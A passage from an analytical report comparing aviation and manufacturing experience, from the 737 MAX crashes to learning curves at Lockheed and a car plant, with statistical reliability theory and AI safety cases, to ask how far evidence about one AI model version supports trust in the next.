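The MAX was derived from older 737s, which most of its first pilots had flown. Its larger engines sat further forward, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing compensated with a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor reading was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could act again five seconds after the pilots countered it. Boeing did not explain the function in the pilots' manuals.

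On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew took off from Bali with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor that moved the tail. They landed safely in Jakarta but did not record everything that happened. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault, countered MCAS more than twenty times and crashed into the Java Sea. The first flight showed that the fault was survivable, but the second captain, who had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, did not find the remedy.

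In November, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the existing procedure for a tail that moves by itself. The following March an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same problem just after take-off and cut the power to the motor that moves the tail. But they were flying so fast that they apparently could not move it with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

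Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including MCAS's dependence on one sensor, its omission from the manuals, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, the badly calibrated sensor and the incomplete log. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS movement but had not simulated the sensor failure that caused it. That failure also set off a stall warning and caused conflicting speed and altitude readings, so pilots in service had far more to interpret than those in the simulator.

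Investigators openly disagreed about the second crash, though none disputed that MCAS had pushed the nose down. Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS and traced the sensor failure to an electrical fault that they blamed on manufacturing. The US board thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. It also joined French investigators in objecting that the Ethiopian report included too little about how the crew had flown the aircraft.

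### Three kinds of early cause

Hidden design faults were decisive in the Comet break-ups and in both MAX crashes. The Comet's pilots could do nothing about the fault, but the MAX's pilots had a remedy if they could identify the problem in time. De Havilland and Boeing had both tested for the danger, but their test conditions differed from airline service in the way that mattered most, so more testing of the same kind would probably not have helped.

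Such faults do not always appear early, so a type can get past its accident hump with a serious one still undiscovered. In 1988 a large part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 over Hawaii, although Boeing had designed the skin so that any tear would stay small. The model had been in service for 20 years by then. This aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than any other 737, according to Cosgrove (1994), in *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*.

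Crews' unfamiliarity with their aircraft contributed to the crashes at Karachi and Salt Lake City, and probably to the one at Strasbourg. But pilots can also be new to an old type. The Strasbourg captain qualified on the A320 in September 1991, more than three years after it entered service, and would have been just as inexperienced on any other aircraft he had recently learned to fly. With a new type, nearly all the pilots are beginners at once, and few colleagues can warn them about how it behaves. The part of the hump that this causes should shrink as the pilots gain experience, even if nobody changes the aircraft.

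Immature procedures and maintenance are harder to identify, because many of the weaknesses existed before the aircraft did. BOAC's take-off instructions for the Comet were clearly immature, and the airline revised them after the crashes. But at Salt Lake City, flight attendants sat away from the exits because that was normal on every type of aircraft, and passengers had already died in burning jets at Denver in 1961 and Rome in 1964. A repair shop could also have miscalibrated a sensor for an old 737, but the error would not have triggered MCAS on that aircraft. Attributing all such weaknesses to the newness of the aircraft would overstate the accident hump.

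### Which fixes outlived the type

Some fixes were useful only on the aircraft that had crashed, while others became rules or normal practice for the whole industry.

| Case | Fix for that type | Change for other types |
|---|---|---|
| Comet take-offs | Reshaped wing edge, new take-off instructions | Test take-offs with the nose deliberately too high |
| Comet cabin | Lower stresses, oval windows | British rule of 1956 that fatigue tests must use a complete cabin with no earlier strength tests |
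| 727 at Salt Lake City | Flexible fuel lines, rerouted cables | Flexible fuel lines, faster evacuation, attendants near exits, training on high descent rates |
| A320 at Strasbourg | Vertical speed shown in full, as "-3300" | Contributed to a 1996 FAA study of how crews use cockpit automation |
| 737 MAX | MCAS compares two sensors, acts once and cannot overpower the pilots; simulator training | US law of 2020 requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the regulator |

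The lessons of the Comet crashes helped rival manufacturers more than the Comet's own maker. The Comet did not carry airline passengers again until 1958, and by then, according to Cosgrove, a Boeing engineer, the designers of the 707 and DC-8 had learned from its failures and designed structures that could tolerate a crack. Boeing had a commercial interest in that account, but Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015) also list the Comet crashes as a milestone in engineers' understanding that an airframe has a limited fatigue life.

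Experience with a new type can also make older types safer. After the Salt Lake City crash, the FAA applied many of its new fire and evacuation rules to aircraft already in service. The accident board had recommended stainless steel fuel lines, but the FAA instead required flexible ones, which stretch when the structure around them deforms. In several later crashes, the fuel lines held even though the fuselage was badly damaged.

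A general fix protects only the operators who adopt it. The Salt Lake City crash was one of many that led the United States to require ground proximity warning systems, which alert a crew that is about to fly into the ground. The country had 14 such accidents in the five years before 1975, five in the next four years, and three in the decade after that. France did not require the system, because early versions had given too many false alarms in French trials. Air Inter had started buying improved equipment for its A320s but had not yet installed it when one of them hit the mountain near Strasbourg.

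### What a replacement brings back

A replacement can bring new hidden faults even if its predecessor had a good record. The 737 had been flying for almost fifty years when the MAX arrived, but no earlier 737 had MCAS, so engineers could not learn about it from that experience. Rules and tests that cover the changed part of a design prevent the return of faults that engineers already understand.

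The other two kinds of cause recur only to the extent that people have to relearn their work. Pilots who moved from propeller aircraft to the 727 had to learn a different way to land. Those who moved from an older 737 to the MAX seemed to have so little to learn that regulators did not require simulator training. That judgement was reasonable for a normal flight, but when the sensor failed, the pilots' experience led them to expect an aircraft without MCAS.

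New AI model versions resemble the MAX more than the 727 in this respect. The chat window usually looks the same after an update, so users have little obvious reason to relearn anything, even though the weights may have changed throughout. If the comparison holds, a new version mainly brings back hidden faults, which users may be slow to suspect. The developer's best protection is to turn each fault it finds into a test for every later version, since a filter tuned to one model's mistakes may do little for the next.

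## Theory: when experience with one design supports trust in the next

Tests built from past failures protect a new version only against faults already found. Trusting it further means believing that it has few undiscovered dangerous faults. Testing can support that belief to some extent, but it soon reaches its limit for the most serious failures.

### The limits of testing

Aviation regulators in the US and Europe want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight-hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that just meets this target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test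 a system for that long before selling it.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how little a test of realistic length shows about a program's reliability. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, failures come at random and at a constant rate, and the observer had no idea beforehand what that rate was. The chance that the program will run for another t hours without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives only even odds of another thousand, and even odds of another billion would require a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours but wants even odds of a million must more or less believe before the test starts that the program will run that long without failing.

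Butler and Finelli came to a similar conclusion about life-critical software in the same year. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) summarises the argument that nobody could convincingly show that complex software had no faults, or feasibly test it enough to show that the remaining faults would rarely cause a catastrophe.

The same difficulty affects self-driving cars. Driving in the US causes about one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would have to drive a self-driving car 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Researchers have not found a way around this. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating the reliability of machine-learning components, still treats proof by mileage as impractical for rare catastrophes.

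Engineers can achieve higher reliability by combining parts. If two parts each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But a single cause can disable both parts, as when a flock of birds stops two engines. Separately written programs don't fail independently either. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which several teams wrote software for the same task. Combining their programs helped, but much less than independence would imply, partly because an input that makes one team's program fail tends to be hard for the others too. If a developer uses one AI model to check another trained on similar data, the two may well have the same weakness.

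A developer's good track record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and all success rates were considered equally likely beforehand. The expected chance that the next product will succeed is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the chance of failure is still about 8%. The same estimate applies to a developer that has released ten AI models without a disaster, under the optimistic assumption that the eleventh is no harder to make safe than the first ten.

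Aviation regulators have responded by certifying software if its developers have followed good practice, without requiring a failure probability. Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, plant designers were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed other protection as well.

### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Airliners seem to achieve such reliability, which is puzzling if tests can't establish it. Downer (2017) explains this in *The Aviation Paradox* by arguing that regulators do not really rely on the tests.

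He starts with the difficulty of knowing whether a test resembles real use in every way that matters. To find out whether an engine can survive swallowing birds, engineers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Even so, experts have argued for years about which birds to use, how many, and at what speed. Such doubts hardly matter if a system may fail once in 10,000 hours, but they are critical if it may fail only once in a billion hours. Downer explains in a later essay, *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, that each tenfold improvement in reliability requires engineers to anticipate circumstances ten times rarer.

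Yet once airlines have flown a type for long enough to check, its reliability has usually matched the prediction. Downer's explanation is that regulators in effect judge the type's predecessors. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume the new aircraft will be about as reliable.

This only works under what he calls design stability, a strong reluctance to adopt new materials, layouts or principles before others have tried them thoroughly. The more similar two designs are, the more we can learn about one from the other's record. A similar predecessor with a long record is enough to predict a new aircraft's reliability, but making aircraft more reliable also requires investigators to find out why they fail and engineers to correct the design. Stability helps here too, because many of the lessons are very specific. An investigator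 may learn how metal fatigues around one arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air, but that knowledge is of little use for a new design without rivets.

Downer probably understates how much of what is learned from one design carries over to the next, as the spread of flexible fuel lines and ground proximity warnings suggests. His argument is strongest for hidden mechanical and software faults and applies less to crews' mistakes.

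In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) argues that aviation's methods transfer poorly to other technologies. He mainly contrasts aviation with nuclear power, which had only about 400 working reactors in 2011, with widely varying designs. After the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, nuclear experts said that those reactors were too different from others for the accidents to be much evidence about the others' safety. Downer replies that, if so, one reactor's accident-free years aren't much evidence about another's safety either. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that dismisses an old model's failures because the new model is different can't also cite the old model's good record.

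### Concorde, composites and fly-by-wire

Concorde is Downer's main example of an airliner that broke with design stability. It flew more than twice as fast as other jets, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear, a nose that moved out of the pilots' line of sight, and a cruising height that put unusual demands on the pressurised cabin. The 14 that entered service made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, and that regulators should not have approved it.

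Concorde's one crash in 50,000 flights is a rate of 20 per million, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 111. The 737-300, -400 and -500, which flew during much of the same period, had 0.37 hull losses per million departures up to 2003. At that rate, Concorde would have had only about a 2% chance of losing an aircraft, so it was probably more dangerous than those 737s, but how much more is very uncertain. Even 50,000 flights without a crash would have been compatible with a rate as high as 60 per million, by the rule of three.

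There is some evidence that Concorde's unusual design played a part. Its engines shared housings in a way that regulations forbid on other airliners, and Downer lists this as a factor in the crash. But its fleet was also tiny and flew fewer hours a day than other jets, so its engineers had little service experience to learn from. We can't separate the effect of a new design from the effect of rarely flying it with only one example.

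Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls are harder for the theory to explain, because manufacturers adopted both without an obvious collapse in safety. Slayton and Spinardi (2016) found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer answers that manufacturers waited until air forces had used both for decades. He adds that engineers who call such a well-tried material radical only confirm how cautious they are.

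The first part of this reply only partly convinces me. Downer himself says that military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than civil ones. Their record can expose the faults of a new technology, but it can't show that the technology is good enough for airlines. Fighter pilots also had little chance to discover that an airline crew might confuse a descent angle with a descent rate, as the A320 crew near Strasbourg probably did.

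The second part of the reply risks making the theory impossible to refute. If a change counts as radical only when it goes badly, design stability will always appear to work. The theory needs a way to measure the size of a change before anyone knows the outcome, but Downer concedes in his essay that regulators could never perfectly define a "light modification". The 737 MAX looked like one, despite MCAS. An overall impression of similarity is therefore of limited use, and it matters more whether the parts that could cause a particular failure have changed.

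### Inferring future safety from past operation

Bishop and his co-authors use a good record to calculate how much longer people can operate a system at an acceptable risk. This is a more modest goal than proving that the system will be safe for its whole life. They developed the method for self-driving cars, which companies often introduce in small numbers before expanding.

An assessor first states a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, nobody knows how often the fault would cause an accident. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through all its use so far without an accident, and let k be the amount of future use divided by the amount of past use. Given a clean record, the probability of no accident during that future use is

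[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

The assessor doesn't know x, so uses the value that gives the lowest result. That value corresponds to a fault of moderate severity, because a very dangerous fault would probably have shown up already and a very mild one would probably do no harm in the period ahead.

The table shows how confident an assessor must be at the start to end up with 95% confidence in the future.

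| Future use, relative to accident-free past use | Required initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 10 times as much | 93% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

An assessor can learn a great deal about the near future from a clean record, but almost nothing about a period 100 times longer than the record covers.

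The method measures use rather than time, so a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the fleet's total use grows with the square of the time elapsed. Suppose the record supports five times as much further use as the fleet has already had, so that total use may reach six times its present level. The fleet reaches that level when the time elapsed has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. After one year of operation, the allowance therefore lasts less than another year and a half, not five years. An AI product that is gaining users quickly would use it up even sooner.

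Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be confident that a self-driving car meant for ordinary roads has no faults, and the same presumably goes for a large language model. They therefore let the assessor claim that accidents are very rare, which works for short periods. The formula also requires the system and the way people use it to stay the same. If developers upgrade a car often, the formula applies only between upgrades, unless they can show that the upgrades have not made the car less safe.

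### What must be believed about a change

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) assign a probability to the belief that a new system is no worse than the old one. If d is the probability that the new system is worse, and the old system is known to fail with probability p on each use, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

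Suppose the old system fails once in a million uses, and the assessor has a 1% doubt about the replacement. The upper bound on the replacement's chance of failure per use is then about 1 in 100. The bound would be almost the same if the old system had never failed, because nearly all of it comes from that 1% doubt.

This bound is extreme because it assumes that a worse system would fail every time, which a few successful tests would rule out. Strigini (2025) gave a milder example in a workshop talk. Suppose engineers claim that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but there is a 10% chance that they are wrong and it fails once in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Such doubts are reasonable even after a thorough assessment. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the 737 MAX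 and Fukushima as cases where the experts were badly wrong. Strigini adds that the estimate improves as the system operates without surprises, but a new version has only just started operating.

Littlewood and colleagues show that even an assessor who is certain the new system is better can become overconfident by taking the old system's odds and updating them with tests of the new one.

For example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the old system fails once in 10 million uses, and a 10% chance that it has a fault that makes it fail once in 100. The replacement is certain to make any such fault 100 times rarer, so that it would cause a failure once in 10,000 uses. The new system then passes 1,000 tests. A fault that appears once in 100 uses would almost certainly have shown up, so an assessor who still assumed the old failure rates would rule it out and expect about 1.5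 failures per 10 million uses. But the improvement also made the fault harder to find, and at once in 10,000 uses it would probably have escaped the tests. The correct estimate is about 92 failures per 10 million uses, about sixty times higher.

Engineering standards often avoid these difficulties by excluding evidence from earlier designs. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the international standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, though they can.

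They describe several kinds of evidence that a change is an improvement, all of which leave some doubt:

- Engineers have removed known defects and changed nothing else, but repairs sometimes introduce new defects.
- They have built the new system with better methods, but a good method occasionally produces a bad system.
- They have added an independent safety monitor, so the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. Even so, added safety devices have occasionally made matters worse.

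Putting a new filter around an unchanged AI model is like adding a monitor, so most of the model's record should still count. Replacing the model is different because training may change its behaviour anywhere, which makes it hard to argue that the developer has removed a few defects and left the rest alone. The developer can usually claim only to have used better methods, and that claim is about what those methods tend to produce, not about this particular model. Keeping the old filter is not enough to justify trust in the new model either. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate how well a monitor protects a self-driving car without considering the particular car.

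Researchers have made some progress on giving old evidence partial weight. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites studies of self-driving cars in which data from before a change strengthen safety claims about the changed car while data on it are still scarce. The results depend on how confident the assessor is that the change was an improvement.

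### A model of repeated replacement

A simple model can illustrate how much frequent replacement might cost. The numbers are invented, and the accident rate has no particular unit.

Suppose that a new version starts with an accident rate of 10, which falls towards a floor of 1 as people learn. The excess above the floor starts at 9 and shrinks exponentially, so that after t years the rate is 1 + 9e^(−t/τ). The time constant τ measures how slowly people learn. After τ years, 37% of the excess remains. If each version lasts T years and nothing carries over to the next, the average rate is

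1 + 9(τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ)).

With a τ of 2 years, a version that lasts 20 years has an average rate of about 1.9, because its rate is near the floor for most of that time. If a new version arrives every six months, the average is about 9.0, because people have to start again before they have learned much.

Now let a share c of what people have learned carry over. If a version starts with an excess E, it ends with Ee^(−T/τ), so the total learned by then, including what came from earlier versions, is 9 − Ee^(−T/τ). The next version keeps a share c of that and starts with an excess of

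9 − c(9 − Ee^(−T/τ)).

After several replacements the starting excess stops changing, and it settles at

E = 9(1 − c)/(1 − ce^(−T/τ)).

Replacing the 9 in the formula for the average rate with this value gives the long-run results in the table.

| Time constant τ | Life of each version T | Carry-over c | Average accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 0 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 6 months | 0 | 9.0 |
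| 2 years | 6 months | 50% | 7.5 |
| 2 years | 6 months | 80% | 5.2 |
| 2 years | 6 months | 95% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 year | 6 months | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 year | 6 months | 80% | 1.4 |

With slow learning, a carry-over of 80% still leaves the average at more than five times the floor, because each replacement removes a fifth of everything learned so far, including lessons from much earlier versions, and the next comes only six months later. About 97% of the learning would have to carry over each time to match the 1.9 of the design that lasts 20 years.

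The model may underestimate how long old lessons last. Once a developer has turned a failure into an automatic test, the test may work as well after ten replacements as after one. A better estimate of c has to come from observation, for instance from measurements of how much know-how factories keep when they change products, or from comparisons of successive AI models.

The model also leaves out the usual reason for replacing a design, which is that the new one is better. Suppose each version's rates, from the starting rate to the floor, were 10% lower than its predecessor's. With a carry-over of 80%, the average would fall from 5.2 to below 1.9 after ten replacements, or five years. Frequent replacement could be safer in the long run even if each new version started out worse than its predecessor was when replaced, provided developers did not use the improvement to give models more dangerous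 work.

### Whether heavy use speeds up learning

The result depends heavily on τ. When τ is 0.1 years (about five weeks), the average is 2.8 even if nothing carries over. Heavy use might make τ that short for AI models, at least for faults that people discover just by using the models.

Littlewood and Strigini give an idea of how much use this takes. They cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once per 5,000 years of running time. A single computer would almost never reveal such a fault, but 10,000 copies running at once accumulate 5,000 years in six months, which gives each such fault a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

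The returns diminish, however, because frequent faults appear first and correcting them leaves the rare ones. During testing of one command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

A fault may also appear without anyone recognising it. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a rare disease, the user may never find out. If an AI system writes a program with a security flaw, an attacker may not exploit it until a year later, by which time the developer may have withdrawn the model. More use brings more of these cases but doesn't make their consequences visible any sooner.

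Some conditions occur only at certain times of year. Bishop and colleagues warn that summer driving is not a suitable sample for predicting safety in winter, and more cars on the road in July would not change that. Similarly, a model used only from March to August would receive no questions from voters during a November election.

Common faults and slow harms may therefore need different time constants. Suppose half of the initial excess comes from faults with a τ of 0.1 year and half from harms with a τ of 2 years. With a new version every six months and no carry-over, the average rate is about 5.9, and the slow harms account for more than 80% of the excess. Most of the familiar complaints would disappear within weeks, so the developer could easily conclude that the model had become safe.

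Once a fault is found, someone also has to correct it. Bishop and colleagues caution that repairs to machine-learning systems may not make them steadily safer, and that the failure rate could simply go up and down. In AI, a correction often reaches users as part of a new version. Slower replacement would leave more time to learn about each model but also delay some of the fixes.

### Safety cases for changed systems

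In several industries, developers must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and researchers have since proposed it for AI.

A safety case covers a specific system, so it does not automatically apply to the next one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a widely available AI model. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case, so the design counts as stable only up to a limit set in advance.

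The safety target in their sketch is a yearly chance of less than one in 10 million that the model will cause an event killing 1,000 or more people. No realistic amount of accident-free use could confirm that. The sketch relies instead on tests suggesting that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm. Such an argument is hard to reuse for the next model, because developers usually replace a model with a more capable one. The old model's failure to complete a dangerous task is then weak evidence that the new one would fail too.

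In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) object that work on the most advanced models tends to assess their capabilities in isolation from the settings where people will use them. They propose separate but connected arguments about the model, the wider system and the ethical trade-offs. With separate arguments, a hospital that replaced the model in a diagnostic system might be able to keep much of its argument about staff training and supervision, but it would have to check whether that argument relied on how the old model behaved. Doctors who had learned to catch the old model's typical errors might miss the new model's.

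Writing a new case by hand for every version may also take too long. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao considers years-long certification unworkable for developers who deploy new models weekly or even daily. He proposes attaching each safety claim, with its evidence and test conditions, to one exact model file identified by a digital fingerprint. Software would then apply fixed rules to decide what happens to the claim when something changes.

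In one of his examples, a developer has established that a set of training data contains no personal information. After training, the system replaces that claim with a score for how well the model resists attempts to find out what was in its training data, which the developer has to measure with new tests. In another example, two models that score 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness vote on each answer, and the system gives the pair the lower score of 0.6. The pair is not guaranteed to do even that well, although the rule may seem cautious. The software can apply such a rule to every new version within seconds, but engineers still need evidence that the rule is right.

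## Production records: learning, forgetting and transfer between products

Manufacturers record how much labour each aircraft or car takes and how many defects it has. Researchers have used those records to measure how much know-how remains after time passes, new workers arrive or the product changes. Nearly all of this work concerns cost or quality, not accidents, but it measures carry-over more directly than accident statistics do.

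### The learning curve

In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft took less labour to build as a manufacturer's total output grew. Engineers came to accept a rule of thumb that each doubling of total output cuts the inputs per aircraft by 20%. The usual formula for this learning curve is

y = aQ^b,

where y is the cost of a unit or the number of defects in it, Q is the number of units built so far, a is the value of y for the first unit, and b is a negative number. Doubling Q multiplies y by 2^b, so a 20% reduction means a b of about −0.32. At that rate the hundredth aircraft takes about 23% as much labour as the first. Progress then slows, because each further doubling takes as many aircraft as the factory has built in its whole history.

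This formula gives an aircraft from ten years ago as much weight as one from last month. To allow for knowledge depreciation, researchers replace Q with a stock of experience K, which shrinks a little every month and grows with output:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1).

Here q is a month's output and λ is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, nothing is lost and K is total output. A factory can lose experience even if nobody forgets anything, for instance when skilled workers leave. If λ is below 1 and output is constant, the stock levels off at q/(1 − λ) and the factory stops improving.

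| Monthly λ | Share of the stock left after a year without output | Time to lose half | Largest stock at constant output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 2.4 months | 4 months' output |
| 0.96 | 61% | 17 months | 25 months' output |
| 1 | 100% | never | no limit |

### Liberty ships

The figure of 0.75 comes from Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), who studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. They compared monthly output and labour across the yards and estimated the λ that best explained the differences in productivity. Yards that started later were more productive from the beginning, so some know-how had reached them from the earlier ones. But once a yard was running, it did not seem to gain further from what the others were learning.

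A λ of 0.75 would mean that a yard forgot almost everything within a year, but later work casts doubt on this estimate. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records in the National Archives to account for changes in what each yard was building. When a yard switches to a more difficult ship, its hours per ship rise, which looks like forgetting if the switch isn't recorded. Thompson found that the yards forgot much more slowly than earlier researchers had thought, and perhaps not at all.

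Anyone comparing successive AI models could likewise mistake harder work for lost know-how.

### The L-1011

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, had unusually good data. Lockheed gave him the hours of labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. Labour per aircraft followed a normal learning curve up to the 112th, built in the fifth year of production, which took about a sixth as much labour as the first. After that, labour per aircraft rose again. Output ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft a year, and Lockheed laid off workers when orders were low and had to train new ones when orders recovered.

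An ordinary learning curve fits the whole series badly. Adding λ to the model removed about three quarters of the remaining error, and the best estimate of λ was 0.96 a month. Part of the loss may be specific to the industry. Lockheed's union contract required it to fill vacancies from within where it could, and one opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had not done before.

In 1978 Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, a variant with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment and galley. Benkard estimated that about 70% of the experience from building the older variants counted towards building it. He also found that the labour required per aircraft is proportional to experience to the power −0.63, so the first -500 needed 0.70^(−0.63) = 1.25 times as much labour as another aircraft of the old kind. He regards 70% as an upper limit on how much experience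 carries over between two entirely different airliners.

A variant that inherits 70% of a factory's experience can keep much more than 70% of the labour saving. Suppose the first aircraft takes 100 units of labour, and experience worth 50 aircraft has cut that to 8.5. A variant that inherits 70% of that experience starts at 10.6 units, so it keeps about 98% of the saving. In the theory section's replacement model, carry-over is the share of the improvement that lasts, so a factory's 70% could correspond to a far higher carry-over there. This applies only if the accident rate falls along the same kind of curve as labour, which nobody has shown.

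### The dispute over forgetting

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that economists have exaggerated organisational forgetting. Two of them had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas, its manufacturer, in the 1980s. According to Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011), Kleiner and colleagues added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to the model. When aircraft are grounded, airlines sometimes demand parts that the factory has to take from unfinished aircraft. With these additions, the model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without any forgetting. Estimated forgetting on the L-1011 also shrank, although they had to use a substitute measure of parts shortages for that aircraft.

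They also point out that costs on both production lines rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Benkard's estimates imply that even three months without any output would raise labour by only about 8%. Workers also come back after a strike, whereas many laid-off workers do not.

The point about parts is more serious, because Benkard's model had no variable for parts shortages. He had tested only whether a 1977 strike explained the rise in labour, and found that it did not. The λ of 0.96 is therefore probably best read as the fastest plausible rate of forgetting for the L-1011. The same omission could have distorted the 70% estimate, since the -500 also arrived while labour per aircraft was rising.

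### New workers and new variants in a car plant

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant over one model year. The manufacturer had just redesigned the car and reorganised the plant around teams, so in many ways the workers were starting again. A computer system tracked every car through several hundred operations and recorded the defects.

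The plant's defects per car fell from about 70 at the start to about 20 after eight weeks and about 10 by the end of the year. Independent inspectors who examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day saw a similar fall, so the drop was not just due to workers reporting fewer problems. The most serious defects fell fastest, which suggests that the plant was prioritizing them.

A second shift started seven weeks after the first, and its workers had spent one week watching the first shift. They had slightly fewer defects than the first shift from the start, and on average 5–10% fewer over the year. If know-how lay mainly in the workers themselves, the second shift should have begun with far more defects.

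Two other findings support this. Keeping absences at the level of the plant's better weeks would have cut defects by only about 1%. The stations that caused the most trouble by day also tended to cause the most trouble at night, when different people worked there. In the published version, Levitt and colleagues (2013) conclude that workers were important in finding the lessons but did not retain most of the knowledge, which stayed in the plant's equipment and in its systems for measuring and correcting problems.

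The plant introduced a second variant of the car 17 weeks after the first and a third 13 weeks after that, all on the same basic platform.

| Change at the plant | Defects at the start | What happened next | Effect on what the plant was already making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second shift | Slightly below the first shift's | Stayed slightly lower on average | First shift's defects about 15% higher for three weeks |
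| Model 2 | Far above Model 1's at the time, but below Model 1's own starting level | Matched Model 1 after four weeks | Model 1's defects up by less than 10% |
| Model 3 | High | Still about 16 per car at the end of the year, against 8 for the others | Model 1's defects up by almost 30%, Model 2's not noticeably changed |

Model 3 was a specialised version of Model 1, but this similarity did not give it an easy start. It caused the most trouble and also disrupted Model 1 the most. Levitt and colleagues suspect that solving Model 3's problems took resources away from Model 1.

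So the plant kept much more of its know-how through a complete change of workers than through a change of product. Know-how built into equipment and procedures remains when workers leave, but some of it, such as a car plant's wrench settings, may fit only one product.

The plant also seemed to lose 3–7% of its accumulated experience each week, which would be a faster rate than Lockheed's. But including forgetting in the model hardly improved its fit, so these figures deserve little weight.

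### Products with a new generation every few months

One airliner variant in eight years is much slower than the pace of AI releases. In *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013) studied a company whose main product, a high-technology hardware component, improved roughly every 6 to 18 months. They used ten years of weekly data covering five generations of the product.

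They found no forgetting. Their estimate of λ was 1.001 a week, with a standard error of 0.002. Even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval would leave about 86% of the stock after a year. But demand grew over the period, and steady production makes it hard to detect forgetting or to estimate what a factory would lose if it stopped. Benkard notes about military aircraft that smooth data may fit a 20% learning rate as well as a 25% rate with some forgetting.

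Know-how carried over strongly from older generations to newer ones, almost entirely in a new generation's first year. During that year, the factory appears to have learned at least as much about the new generation from making a unit of an older one as from making a unit of the new one. Since it had already made far more of the old products, most of its initial knowledge of the new one came from them. None of this know-how carried over to the company's other products, which used the same scientific principles but differed in shape and purpose.

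According to the managers, one reason was that engineers tested later generations of the component better, using methods they had learned on the early ones. The company also kept making the old generations alongside the new, so engineers could continue to learn from both. AI developers keep old models alongside new ones only for a while, withdrawing most of them within months.

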